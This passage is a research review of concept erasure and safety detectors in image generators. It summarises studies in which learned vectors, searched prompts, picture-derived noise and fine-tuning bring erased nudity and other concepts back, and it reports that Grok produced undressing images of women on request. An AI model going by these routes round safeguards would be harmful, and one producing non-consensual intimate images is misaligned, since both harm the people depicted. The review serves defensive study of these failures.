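Nudity is a harder test than church because many different requests lead to it. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of erasing it from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They attacked the edited models with one method that learns a vector and another that searches for words. They also used CMMD (lower is better) to measure how far the edited models' pictures for 5,000 ordinary captions had moved from the original model's.

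| Method | Recovered by learned vector | Recovered by searched words | Change in ordinary pictures (CMMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 69% | 92% | 13.94 |
| UCE | 79% | 92% | 4.05 |
| DUO | 1% | 47% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 4% | 8% | 139.47 |
| Push–pull anchoring | 20% | 83% | 1.43 |

STEREO again resists attacks but damages other pictures. Push–pull anchoring, the method of Chatthee and colleagues, disturbs other pictures least. It pushes the erased concept's keys and values away from their old direction but preserves a set share of their original similarity to a broader concept. "Barack Obama" should lose what is particular to Obama and remain close to "person". However, searched words still recovered nudity in 83% of cases, so the method doesn't escape the trade-off. DUO, an earlier method that trains the model on preferences between pictures, also does nearly perfectly under one attack and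 only moderately well under the other. Chatthee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't train for robustness and may remain vulnerable.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *AEGIS*, that an edit can be both robust and gentle. They found that erasing the word "nudity" with ESD changed the model's response to that word and a close synonym, but hardly changed its response to other related words. They attribute this to the chosen word lying away from the centre of a cluster of meanings. AEGIS therefore searches for a vector near the centre during training and uses it to guide the erasure.

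To limit the damage, AEGIS penalises distance from the original weights θ₀, but only when erasure pulls against that goal. Let g be the gradient for erasure and r = θ − θ₀ the change made so far. If g·r is negative, the next training step would move the weights further from the original, and AEGIS corrects it:

g′ = g − ω (g·r / ‖r‖²) r, with ω between 0 and 1

At ω = 1, this applies to a training step the same projection that removes a concept direction from activations. The corrected step no longer moves the weights directly away from θ₀. AEGIS keeps ω small early in training so that erasure comes first.

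Three attacks that search for prompts succeeded against AEGIS in 12.1%, 8.5% and 3.5% of cases, compared with 93.6%, 79.6% and 33.1% against UCE. AEGIS raised FID only from 16.7 to 17.4, about as much as UCE did. This is impressive, but FID compares a collection of pictures with real photographs, so a model can draw quite different pictures from before and still score well. STEREO's FID in the same comparison was 18.3, which would suggest that it is nearly harmless too, but Chatthee and colleagues found otherwise. It would help to compare AEGIS's pictures with the original model's.

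Some of the damage is avoidable. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests its own method, CeFlune, against others on Stable Diffusion 3. CeFlune erased concepts about as often as an older method, ConceptPrune (96.8% of cases versus 97.8%), but its CLIP score was almost ten points higher. For newer transformer models, *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded less often against its method than against any of the others it tested.

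These attacks mostly work through words or vectors that stand in for words. According to *VisualErase* (2026), the robust methods also focus on prompts and embeddings, so an erased concept can still be recovered through images.

### Inputs other than words

To test that opening, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, erased ten everyday concepts, such as aeroplanes and frogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then gave the edited models prompts, learned vectors and starting noise derived from a picture of the concept, and used an object detector to count how often the concept came back. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts.

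| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Vector learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Vector learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Picture-derived noise, edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Picture-derived noise, original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

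Receler's training helps against adversarial prompts and partly against learned vectors, but it gives almost no protection against starting noise that comes from a picture.

The last two rows show results with an empty prompt. When Weng and colleagues named the erased concept in the prompt instead, it came back less often, though still in more than half the images when they worked with the edited model. This is what we would expect if the edit works by avoidance, because the edit acts on the word and an empty prompt doesn't contain it.

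The 90% figures need careful interpretation because noise derived from a photograph of an aeroplane already contains much of the aeroplane, so the model is partly reproducing a picture the user supplied. This matters more for editing an existing picture than for creating the concept from nothing. Weng and colleagues call the tests with the original model "black-box", but those tests need a model of the same design whose weights are available, and a service that accepts raw vectors or noise. Many hosted services accept only words and pictures.

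They also propose a repair, IRECE. Partway through denoising, it uses attention maps to find the region that belongs to the erased concept, replaces that region with fresh noise and lets the edited model finish. This resembles the patch replacement that Cassano and colleagues used with sparse autoencoders. In the hardest test, the concept's return rate fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. But the attacker in that test holds the edited weights and can run them without IRECE, so the repair makes more sense for an operator who runs the model for other people.

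### BLOCK: replacing a layer

A developer who publishes weights needs a safeguard that users can't simply leave out. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* presents one called BLOCK, which builds an interpretable layer into the model.

In FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity, the text encoder's output passes through a small layer before it reaches the part that makes the image. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but learns to reproduce the layer's output instead of its own input. If the original layer turns x into y, the transcoder computes

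z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training makes ŷ as close to y as possible. As in SAeUron, there are sixteen times as many features as inputs, and only 32 are active at once. Training needs prompts but no images, because everything it has to copy happens before image generation begins. It took between 10 and 100 minutes, depending on the model.

BLOCK removes a concept by finding the features that are active on the concept's name and rewriting their columns in W_dec, so that the name produces what an empty prompt would. For example, if "Van Gogh" activates feature 3 with a value of 2 and the empty prompt activates feature 7 with a value of 0.5, BLOCK replaces column 3 with 0.25 times column 7. "Van Gogh" then contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 times column 7, the same as the empty prompt. Rewriting the columns for every paired feature takes about a second per concept.

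A known weakness is that concepts share features. If "Monet" also activates feature 3, erasing Van Gogh removes part of Monet's meaning too. And a phrase that suggests Van Gogh through other features is unaffected.

The tests used the 20 objects of UnlearnCanvas and ten distinct styles. The benchmark's own style classifier recognised almost no styles in pictures from these newer models, so a general vision-language model classified them instead. Its answers matched those of two human raters on 84 of the 89 pictures where the raters agreed. The "no edit" column below gives the share of pictures in which it did not find the requested style when nothing had been erased.

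| Generator | Style missing, no edit | Style missing, UCE | Style missing, BLOCK | Object missing, UCE | Object missing, BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 68.2% | 67.4% | 88.6% | 87.5% | 93.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 37.9% | 61.8% | 69.6% | 84.5% | 68.0% |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2% | 68.6% | 86.8% | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8% | 76.8% | 85.4% | 75.4% | 90.2% |

The "no edit" column gives the baseline for the style results. On FLUX, UCE scores 67.4% and the unedited model scores 68.2%, so UCE had no measurable effect. BLOCK's 88.6% is a real gain of about 20 points over the baseline. The object results are easier to interpret, because unedited models drew the objects recognisably about 95% of the time.

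BLOCK performed best in every case except removing objects from Stable Diffusion 3.5, where UCE removed far more. However, UCE left only 82.2% of other objects recognisable there, compared with 93.0% for BLOCK. Over up to ten successive removals, UCE deteriorated quickly, while BLOCK deteriorated gradually because each of its removals rewrites its own set of columns. BLOCK was less effective on styles absent from the transcoder's training data. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it removed 52.6% of these, compared with 71.2% of familiar styles.

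Editing reduces unsafe output but does not eliminate it. On FLUX, the risky prompts from *Safe Latent Diffusion* led to 605 detections of nudity without an edit, 173 with UCE and 153 with BLOCK. One kind of adversarial prompt succeeded in 58.1% of attempts on unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5, 43.4% after UCE and 25.2% after BLOCK. Across the adversarial tests on the two diffusion models, BLOCK roughly halved the success rate. It still failed in a quarter to a third of attempts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so it needs other safeguards around it.

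In Lu and colleagues' terms, BLOCK is avoidance. It changes what reaches the image-generating part of the model, but that part can still generate everything it could before. The reported attacks all search for prompts, so they don't show how BLOCK would fare against learned vectors or visual starting points, which exposed weaknesses in UCE and Receler.

### What white-box persistence protects

The paper's boldest claim is that BLOCK persists under white-box access. It argues that a user can detach a sparse autoencoder and get the original model back, whereas removing BLOCK's transcoder stops text from reaching the image generator. This is true, and it gives BLOCK an advantage over add-on code, but not over UCE or ESD, which also leave nothing to detach.

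The claim that BLOCK "cannot be detached" is much weaker than a claim that it "cannot be undone". It is based on the model's design, and the robustness experiments don't test what happens when someone changes the weights. People who want the erased concept in FLUX.1 dev or Stable Diffusion 3.5 have little need to undo the edit, because the unedited weights are already public. BLOCK therefore protects only people who choose the edited copy or have no other.

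Persistence matters more when a developer edits a model before its first release, so that no unedited copy circulates. The public FLUX.2 file, for example, already includes its suppression. Persistence may also help when a company passes a model to customers who would switch off an inconvenient filter but wouldn't bother to alter weights.

Further training can bring an erased concept back. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a model edited with ESD-u to erase golf balls generated them again after fine-tuning on a few dozen pictures. ESD-x was about four times as resistant. The paper's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning can directly reverse ESD-u's edits because it changes the same weights. Styles returned more slowly than objects, perhaps because they are spread over more of the network. With UCE, 80% of pictures still showed a golf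 ball before any fine-tuning, which is another sign of how much its results vary with the settings.

### Leaving the concept out of training

A model may still produce unsafe images after such images are filtered out of its training data, even though it should then have no unsafe concept to restore. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained the same generator on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. Cleaner data reduced unsafe output, but 13.6% of the output was still classified as unsafe after the removal of every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged. Some of this may be false alarms, and some may come from the model combining harmless ingredients. A text encoder trained for safety lowered the figure to 9.6%. Fine-tuning on entirely safe data then raised the unsafe share by 8.7 percentage points, so a later developer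 could weaken the protection without meaning to.

Because generators can combine concepts they learned separately, child-safety organisations recommend removing CSAM from datasets and also keeping images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) examined how much protection comes from filtering all images of children out of the training data.

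The test used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, because using the real target would be illegal and wrong. Like the real target, the substitute combines two concepts, and the filter removes only one of them.

The first difficulty was filtering accurately. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best found 93.9% of the images that showed a child, but also flagged 35.0% of those that didn't. In a collection of billions, the roughly 6% of images showing children that it missed would amount to millions of pictures.

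They then trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design from scratch, with and without filtering, on one collection of 2.3 million images and another of 34.3 million. Human raters judged whether each output showed a child wearing glasses. The measure of difficulty was the number of attempts n needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, this is the smallest n for which

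1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

With r = 1/4, for example, 11 attempts are enough. A secure model would need a number so large that nobody would persist.

The filtered models needed 12 attempts on the smaller collection and 9 on the larger. Filtering clearly lowered the raters' confidence that they were looking at a child with glasses, and the children they did see looked about seven years older, but a dozen attempts would not stop a determined person. After further training on pictures of children, the filtered model from the smaller collection needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the one from the larger collection needed no more. Filtering made no significant difference when the researchers adapted a model to one particular child, though that comparison used few images and only five raters.

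Filtering also had side effects. The model trained on the larger collection became worse at drawing playgrounds, and women in its pictures of mothers looked older. A more selective filter fixed some of these problems but caused others.

A better detector would leave fewer children in the data, so Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect one. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the Pokémon Sprigatito, a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses, a combination absent from the original training data. When they scrambled the name to remove the Spanish word for a small cat and also trained the text encoder, 85 of 100 images showed the character with glasses.

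A model that already knows cats and cartoons can learn to generate a cartoon cat fairly easily, and glasses are an imperfect substitute for what a real offender would want. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their substitutes. They conclude that filtering, as currently practised, gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones, and that even perfect detection might not prevent abuse once the weights are public. They did not test filtering together with the other checks that a hosted service can run. Combined with those checks, the small difficulty that filtering adds may be more useful.

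Filtering has worked better in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text on dual-use biology withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, without losing general ability. Expert biology may be harder to relearn because it consists of many facts, few of which follow from the rest, whereas a visual concept can be mostly a new arrangement of shapes and textures that the generator can already draw.

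## How much does concept editing add to misuse that is already possible?

Someone who wants a harmful image seldom needs to restore an erased concept, because many other generators never had it erased. The risk added by concept editing is therefore the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with a plain request, a model without safeguards or a downloaded LoRA adapter. Even an effective edit adds no risk if it only replaces one of these methods.

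### Asking a hosted tool

In January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs posted there, and it produced such images. The users made each request in a line of text, without access to Grok's weights or activations. Most models that accept both text and pictures can edit images in this way, so the failure at X was in the protection around an ordinary function. Some services, such as Google's Gemini, have policies and technical safeguards against this use.

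The problem extends beyond one company. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Hugging Face's Spaces, web pages where anyone can run a model without installing it. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model to read the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. About 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users supplied.

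This count covers only checks that developers wrote into their Spaces' code. A Space with no filter could still be safe if its model had been trained not to draw nudity. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore tested the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, using an AI-generated picture of a woman and a single plain request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. One picture and one request are too few to reliably estimate any model's refusal rate, but they show that most of these popular tools did this without any edit to the model or trick in the prompt.

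To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up fake image-editing Spaces, which for a week recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. The Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model classed 73% of them as sexual. Of those, 83%, or about 650 requests, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of these people were women. About 50 requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6% concerned a recognisable public figure.

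Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not presented their Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high, because the Spaces always failed and a person who reworded a failed request five times added five entries. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that would identify users, so nobody knows how many people sent the requests. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people, and they give no error rate for the automatic sorting, though they checked part of it by hand. Even with these limits, the demand does not look small, but the 73% describes a week of traffic to a few unfamiliar, broken pages, not the use of Hugging Face as a whole.

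Two days after the findings came out, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking Hugging Face what, if anything, it was doing to protect women and children. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images, so Hugging Face can't easily argue that looking for them is impractical.

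### Running an open model

Someone with a suitable computer can avoid hosted services. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested what five open models generate with their external filters switched off. Three were standard models, and two were fine-tuned community versions that their makers advertise as able to produce sexual content. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 images, with at least four ratings per image.

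Prompts for gore produced violent images 89.2% of the time. The rate was 47.6% for sexual content, 46.0% for hate speech, 43.6% for harmful stereotypes and 34.5% for self-harm. These figures include images that the raters considered only mildly harmful. Without those images, the rate falls to 38.4% for sexual content and 85.2% for violence.

Whether the fine-tuned models are much worse for sexual content depends on who judges. If they were, that would show how much changing the weights adds to misuse.

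| Model | Judged sexual by people | Flagged as sexual by OpenAI's moderation system |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 66% | 10.4% |
| First community model | 54% | 45.8% |
| Second community model | 50% | 32.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36% | 10.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32% | 10.6% |

Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the community models are particularly prone to sexual content. The automatic filter's results support this, but human raters judged more images sexual from FLUX, an unmodified model, than from any other. They rated only 50 images per model, and the gap between first and second place is six images. The filter's errors are a larger problem. It missed about 70% of the images that people judged sexual, and the share it missed evidently varied between models. FLUX's images may have been milder and so harder to flag. If so, fine-tuning does more to make sexual images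 explicit than to make them possible, but the published results don't settle this.

The harmful images that unmodified models produce are often not clearly realistic. Raters found 30.9% of FLUX's harmful images clearly realistic, compared with 63.3% of its safe ones. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, only 1.7% of the harmful images were clearly realistic. An adapter or concept edit that made harmful images reliably convincing would therefore help an attacker. The steering methods that Cassano and colleagues examined are poor candidates at present because they damaged around half of the images.

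Filters on finished images would apply equally to all these routes, since they examine only the picture. The commercial ones in the study differed widely:

- **Sexual content.** OpenAI's system was right 98.2% of the time when it flagged an image but caught only 30.4% of the sexual ones. Amazon's Rekognition caught 70.7%, and about a third of its flags were wrong.
- **Violence.** OpenAI's system caught 68.6% and Rekognition 63.4%, both with few false alarms.
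- **Stereotypes and hate speech.** Both systems missed nearly everything. OpenAI's has no category for either, so the researchers used its highest score on any category instead.

The 30.4% depends on the chosen threshold as much as on the system. OpenAI's scores ranked sexual images above safe ones very well, with an AUC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An operator who flagged images at a lower score would catch more of them but get more false alarms. Changing the threshold would not help much with stereotypes, because the ranking there was no better than chance. An attacker has little reason to edit the model when a filter misses this much. A filter that works should also catch pictures from an edited model.

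### What child-protection analysts see

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, has the best data on the gravest kind of misuse. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that its analysts assessed in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in British law's most severe category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

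The number of still images has risen sharply since. Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that analysts found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, some showing children under two. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) puts the counts at 6,310 and just over 4,500, so the monthly rate nearly tripled.

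Children are also reporting more faked images of themselves. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these may involve ordinary image editing rather than AI, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

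These figures count what analysts assessed or what children reported. They rise when there is more material, but also when analysts search harder or more children hear of the service. AI material is still a small part of what the foundation handles, but its analysts can't see what people keep on their own devices or share through encrypted channels, so the true totals are certainly higher.

The foundation doesn't divide its counts by technique, but it reports that offenders prefer open models that run offline, and that LoRA adapters are driving the growth because they need little skill, time or money. One dark-web forum examined in December 2025 offered 202 models, including some trained to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. Some offender communities warn members against using hosted services, where a company might trace them.

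People also share adapters publicly. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that Hugging Face hosted downloadable models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities. A company spokesperson asked people to report such content, but didn't answer when asked whether the company was proactively looking for it.

### What an edit would add

| Route | What the user needs | Evidence of misuse |
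|---|---|---|
| Request to a hosted tool | A web browser | Grok in January 2026, and requests to the AI Forensics decoys |
| Open model without filters | A suitable computer and some setting up | Offenders' preferred kind of model, according to the Internet Watch Foundation |
| Downloaded adapter | The same, plus a small file | 202 models on a single forum |
| Concept edit | White-box access, and either a ready-made direction or the skill to find one | No known case |

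The last row covers edits aimed at a particular concept direction, such as steering. It excludes ordinary LoRA adapters, which also change the weights but learn from example pictures, so their makers don't need to know how the model represents anything. If adapters counted as concept edits, such edits would already be a leading cause of harm.

The most common request in the AI Forensics decoys was to undress a private person in a photograph. The photograph supplies the person's likeness and the model generates the rest, which seven of nine models did when asked. A direction for nudity would only duplicate what those seven already do. It also wouldn't help someone who wanted many new pictures of one private person without starting from a photograph each time, because the model has no representation of that person to strengthen, though an adapter can add one.

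An edit has a real advantage in a narrower case, where a model understands a concept but a safeguard suppresses it, no comparable unguarded model exists, and the attacker has the weights but no suitable training pictures. A method such as Concept Steerers can derive a direction from a few words, while an adapter needs example pictures. If the direction also worked in reverse, as expected from the symmetry argument, it might bring the concept back with less effort than further training. But comparable unguarded models exist today, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues needed only prompts to get harmful images out of them.

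### What the lack of known cases means

There is no documented incident of misuse through concept editing. The Grok episode and the requests to the decoys did not involve it. The Internet Watch Foundation's chapter on how offenders generate abuse material describes prompts, fine-tuning and adapters, but not steering or any other edit of a concept direction.

That is weak evidence that such incidents don't happen. A finished picture looks the same whether its maker used a prompt, an adapter or a steering vector. Image files sometimes carry a record of the software and adapters behind them, but offenders can strip it out, and a home-made edit might leave no record in the first place. Suppose 50 people had misused a concept edit, and each case had a 1% chance of coming to light as such. The chance of hearing of none would be

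0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

We should expect a lack of reports in that case too. Analysts might notice a finished tool sooner than a private experiment, since people advertise tools and discuss them on forums. The lack of reports is therefore somewhat better evidence against a popular packaged tool than against isolated use.

The better reason to think the added risk is low today is that there are easier ways to misuse image generators. There is plenty of evidence for this, and the argument doesn't depend on anyone detecting edits. But it applies to present conditions, and three changes would weaken it.

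The first is better protection of base models. If every capable open model came with sexual concepts erased, plain prompts would fail more often and a way to restore those concepts would be more useful. Even then, an edit would have to improve on fine-tuning, which can also restore erased concepts. Older models would also remain in circulation, so the advantage would grow only as they became outdated.

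Concept editing could add to misuse sooner if it became easier to use. Undressing apps spread because they turned a technical task into an upload and a click, and the Internet Watch Foundation reports that single applications now combine abilities that used to require separate tools. Concept editing is mostly available as research code today. If someone built it into a popular image program with a library of ready-made directions, people would no longer need the skill it now requires. People who can install a program but can't train an adapter would gain the most, though many of them could already download one.

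A slider on a hosted service is the clearest case of a new capability, because users there usually can't load their own adapters or switch off the filters. If an operator offered a slider for body exposure or apparent age, a user might use it to produce an image that the prompt filter would have blocked. Offenders who avoid hosted services for fear of being traced would gain little from it, but it would suit people like those who asked Grok to undress women, who had no such fear. This is also the easiest of these risks to manage, because the operator decides which sliders to offer.

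### Rules on undressing tools

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to prohibit AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 adds both prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. They cover placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

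The ban agreed in May applies not only to tools made for the purpose but also to suppliers whose systems lack reasonable measures to prevent such images, and to deployers, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the images must be realistic and show an identifiable person. Under the rules described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), altering an existing picture doesn't count as manipulation if it exposes no more of the body and doesn't change the nature of any sexual activity shown.

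The AI Act's new prohibition does not depend on the technique used. A company that edited an open model into an undressing tool and offered it in the EU would seem to be covered just as if it had trained the tool from scratch. It is less clear whether the ban covers a person who edits a model at home. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as covering users who create such images of real people, but the Act generally exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and it isn't obvious how the ban fits with that exemption. It is also doubtful whether a file containing only a concept direction is an "AI system".

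The phrase "reasonable measures" may matter most for developers of open models. Concept erasure is an obvious candidate. It is up to regulators and courts to decide whether erasure is still reasonable when a skilled user can undo it, and the research on erasure offers evidence for both sides.

Other EU rules apply to people rather than AI systems. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise producing or altering sexually explicit material that appears to show a real person and then making it available to the public. That covers someone who shares the output of an edited model, but not someone who keeps it. A proposed revision of the EU's child sexual abuse directive would criminalise creating, fine-tuning or possessing a model designed to produce abuse material. It was still under negotiation when the Internet Watch Foundation published its report.

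British law is more explicit about changing a model, at least for child sexual abuse. The bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for that purpose, and Free Press Journal reports that adapting a model for it is now illegal. Developing such a generator carries up to five years in prison. "Adapting" would naturally include a concept edit, even if the person never shared the model.

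Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent has been an offence since 6 February 2026. Someone could commit this offence by using an edited model, or any other method, to make such an image. Editing the model without making an image would not by itself be that offence.

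## Can internal signals catch harmful content during generation?

A company that hosts an image generator can read the model's activations at every denoising step, so it can check an image before it is finished. Possible signals include attention weights, predicted noise, the partly formed image, and the SAE features that located objects so well in earlier tests. Any of these might reveal a harmful request that a prompt filter misses.

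### What a prompt filter misses

The same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe images. Liu generated ten images for each of 7,640 prompts on harmful subjects, changing only the starting noise. About 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, but only 54% of the images were unsafe. A filter that uses only the prompt cannot separate the safe images from the unsafe ones it produces.

Words that are harmless individually can also combine into a harmful meaning. The denoiser has to combine them to draw the scene, so its activations may reveal harmful content that a word list would miss. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared plainly sexual prompts with disguised versions of them. The text encoder's vectors for the plain and disguised prompts formed separate clusters, but the denoiser's noise predictions for them largely overlapped.

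IGD is a small classifier trained on the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50, using plain unsafe prompts and ordinary captions. It was right 91.0% of the time in the test with plain unsafe prompts and 93.9% in the test with disguised ones. None of seven tools that read only the prompt averaged above 65%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because accuracy depends on the threshold for flagging a prompt. OpenAI's moderation tool, for example, was right only 61.8% of the time, but its scores usually ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones (AUC 0.91).

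### How AHV-D&S works

Zhang and colleagues designed AHV-D&S (attention head vector detection and suppression) for diffusion transformers. It works on each word of the prompt separately and needs no training.

The first step is to measure how sensitive each attention head is to each word. Let A_k[i, t] be the weight that patch i gives to word t in head k. The sensitivity S_k(t) is the average of the highest 5% of these weights, which come from about 51 of the 1,024 patches in a small FLUX picture. An average over all patches would dilute the signal, since most concepts fill only part of the picture.

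FLUX.1 dev has 57 blocks with 24 heads each, so every word gets a list of 1,368 sensitivities:

v(t) = (S₁(t), S₂(t), …, S₁₃₆₈(t))

Zhang and colleagues computed the attention head vector for 1,500 prompts about 100 kinds of object, and matching each vector to its nearest neighbour identified the object 98.7% of the time. However, each object had its own name in the prompts, so the test shows only that the vectors distinguish words, which is easier than recognising the same meaning in different words.

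AHV-D&S next compares the vector with stored references. The safe references are the average vectors for the 100 kinds of object. For sexual content there is one risky reference, averaged over ten prompts. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:

risk(t) = highest similarity to a risky reference − highest similarity to a safe reference

A positive result marks the word as risky. But in a disguised prompt, each word may resemble the risky reference only slightly. AHV-D&S therefore makes words easier to flag in heads that respond more to the risky concept than to safe ones. In each of these heads, it multiplies the safe similarity by 1 − s, where s is the difference in response.

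Suppose a word's similarity is 0.70 to the risky reference and 0.74 to the nearest safe one. The risk is 0.70 − 0.74 = −0.04, so most heads do not treat the word as risky. In a head with s = 0.1, the risk is 0.70 − 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.034, so that head treats the word as risky.

The vectors change as the picture forms, so AHV-D&S updates its estimate of them during denoising. It gets the first estimate from one trial step, and each update gives the new measurement a weight of 0.2 and the old estimate a weight of 0.8.

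To suppress a risky word, the method subtracts 50 times the risk from the word's attention scores before the head converts the scores into weights. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a risk of 0.034 multiplies the word's weight by e^(−1.7), or about 0.18. The head then rescales all the weights to add up to 1, so the patches draw more on the rest of the prompt. Suppression runs only in the early and middle steps, when the vectors distinguish concepts best.

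### How much still gets through

The results for each protected model are percentages of the same model's result without protection, not shares of the test images. For sexual content, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 explicit prompts and counted the body parts that a detector found. The 45.9% for FLUX is consistent with 111 detections without protection and 51 with it. The 38.0% for Qwen-Image is consistent with 92 detections without protection and 35 with it.

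| Test | Remaining with the best of six other methods | Remaining with AHV-D&S |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, FLUX | 61.3% | 45.9% |
| Sexual content, Qwen-Image | Not compared | 38.0% |
| Blood | 75.2% | 33.4% |
| Horror | 82.4% | 52.3% |
| Weapons | 83.5% | 35.2% |
| Drug use | 78.3% | 22.7% |
| Risky prompts collected from users | 50.7% | 40.9% |
| Adversarial prompts, first set | 36.1% | 28.3% |
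| Adversarial prompts, second set | 61.8% | 59.1% |
| Adversarial prompts, third set | 97.3% | 69.2% |

AHV-D&S beats the other methods throughout, but it lets through far too much harmful content to be the only safeguard. The sexual-content figure slightly overstates the problem, because bellies and armpits account for 27 of the 51 remaining detections on FLUX. If we count only breasts, buttocks and genitals, 24 of 62 detections remain, or 39%. Three people rated how explicit the pictures were, from 1 (no sexual content) to 5. The average fell from 3.70 to 2.39, a little above "mildly suggestive".

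On the third adversarial set, a plain list of forbidden words did much better than AHV-D&S, cutting the risk to 32.2%, but it stopped almost nothing in the other two sets or among the users' prompts. An operator would benefit from running both, since a word list adds almost no overhead. All these prompt sets predate AHV-D&S, so they don't show how it would perform against someone trying to evade it specifically.

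The effect on ordinary pictures was small. For 1,000 everyday captions, the CLIP score fell from 30.96 to 30.84 with protection against sexual content and to 30.46 with protection against the four other harms. Raters judged image quality to be the same. But everyday captions are rarely close to the suppressed concepts, and Zhang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the method would alter a picture of a swimmer or an operating theatre. Such changes are more likely at greater strength. At six times the normal strength, the share of sexual content remaining fell to 29.7%, but the method degraded ordinary pictures more.

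Every picture also takes 8.2 seconds instead of 5.8, whether or not the request is harmful. More than half of the delay comes from updating the vectors. The updates may not be worth the extra time, because keeping the first estimate throughout left slightly less sexual content (43.2%).

Like the other detectors in this section, AHV-D&S suits hosted services, where an attacker can send prompts but can't switch it off.

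### Stopping the picture early

AHV-D&S weakens risky words and finishes the picture. A detector can instead stop generation, which saves time but turns every false alarm into a refusal. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such detector, CSTI.

Many generators run the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. CSTI reads that difference at one middle layer:

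D = H(prompt) − H(empty prompt)

At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, the method computes the average of D over all patches and the typical size of D regardless of sign, for each channel (entry of the activation vector). It gives these values to a linear probe, which is trained on 144 examples of the harmful concept and 256 safe ones, with no adversarial prompts. The signal takes little extra compute because the generator already computes both versions, but a fast generator that skips the second run wouldn't produce it.

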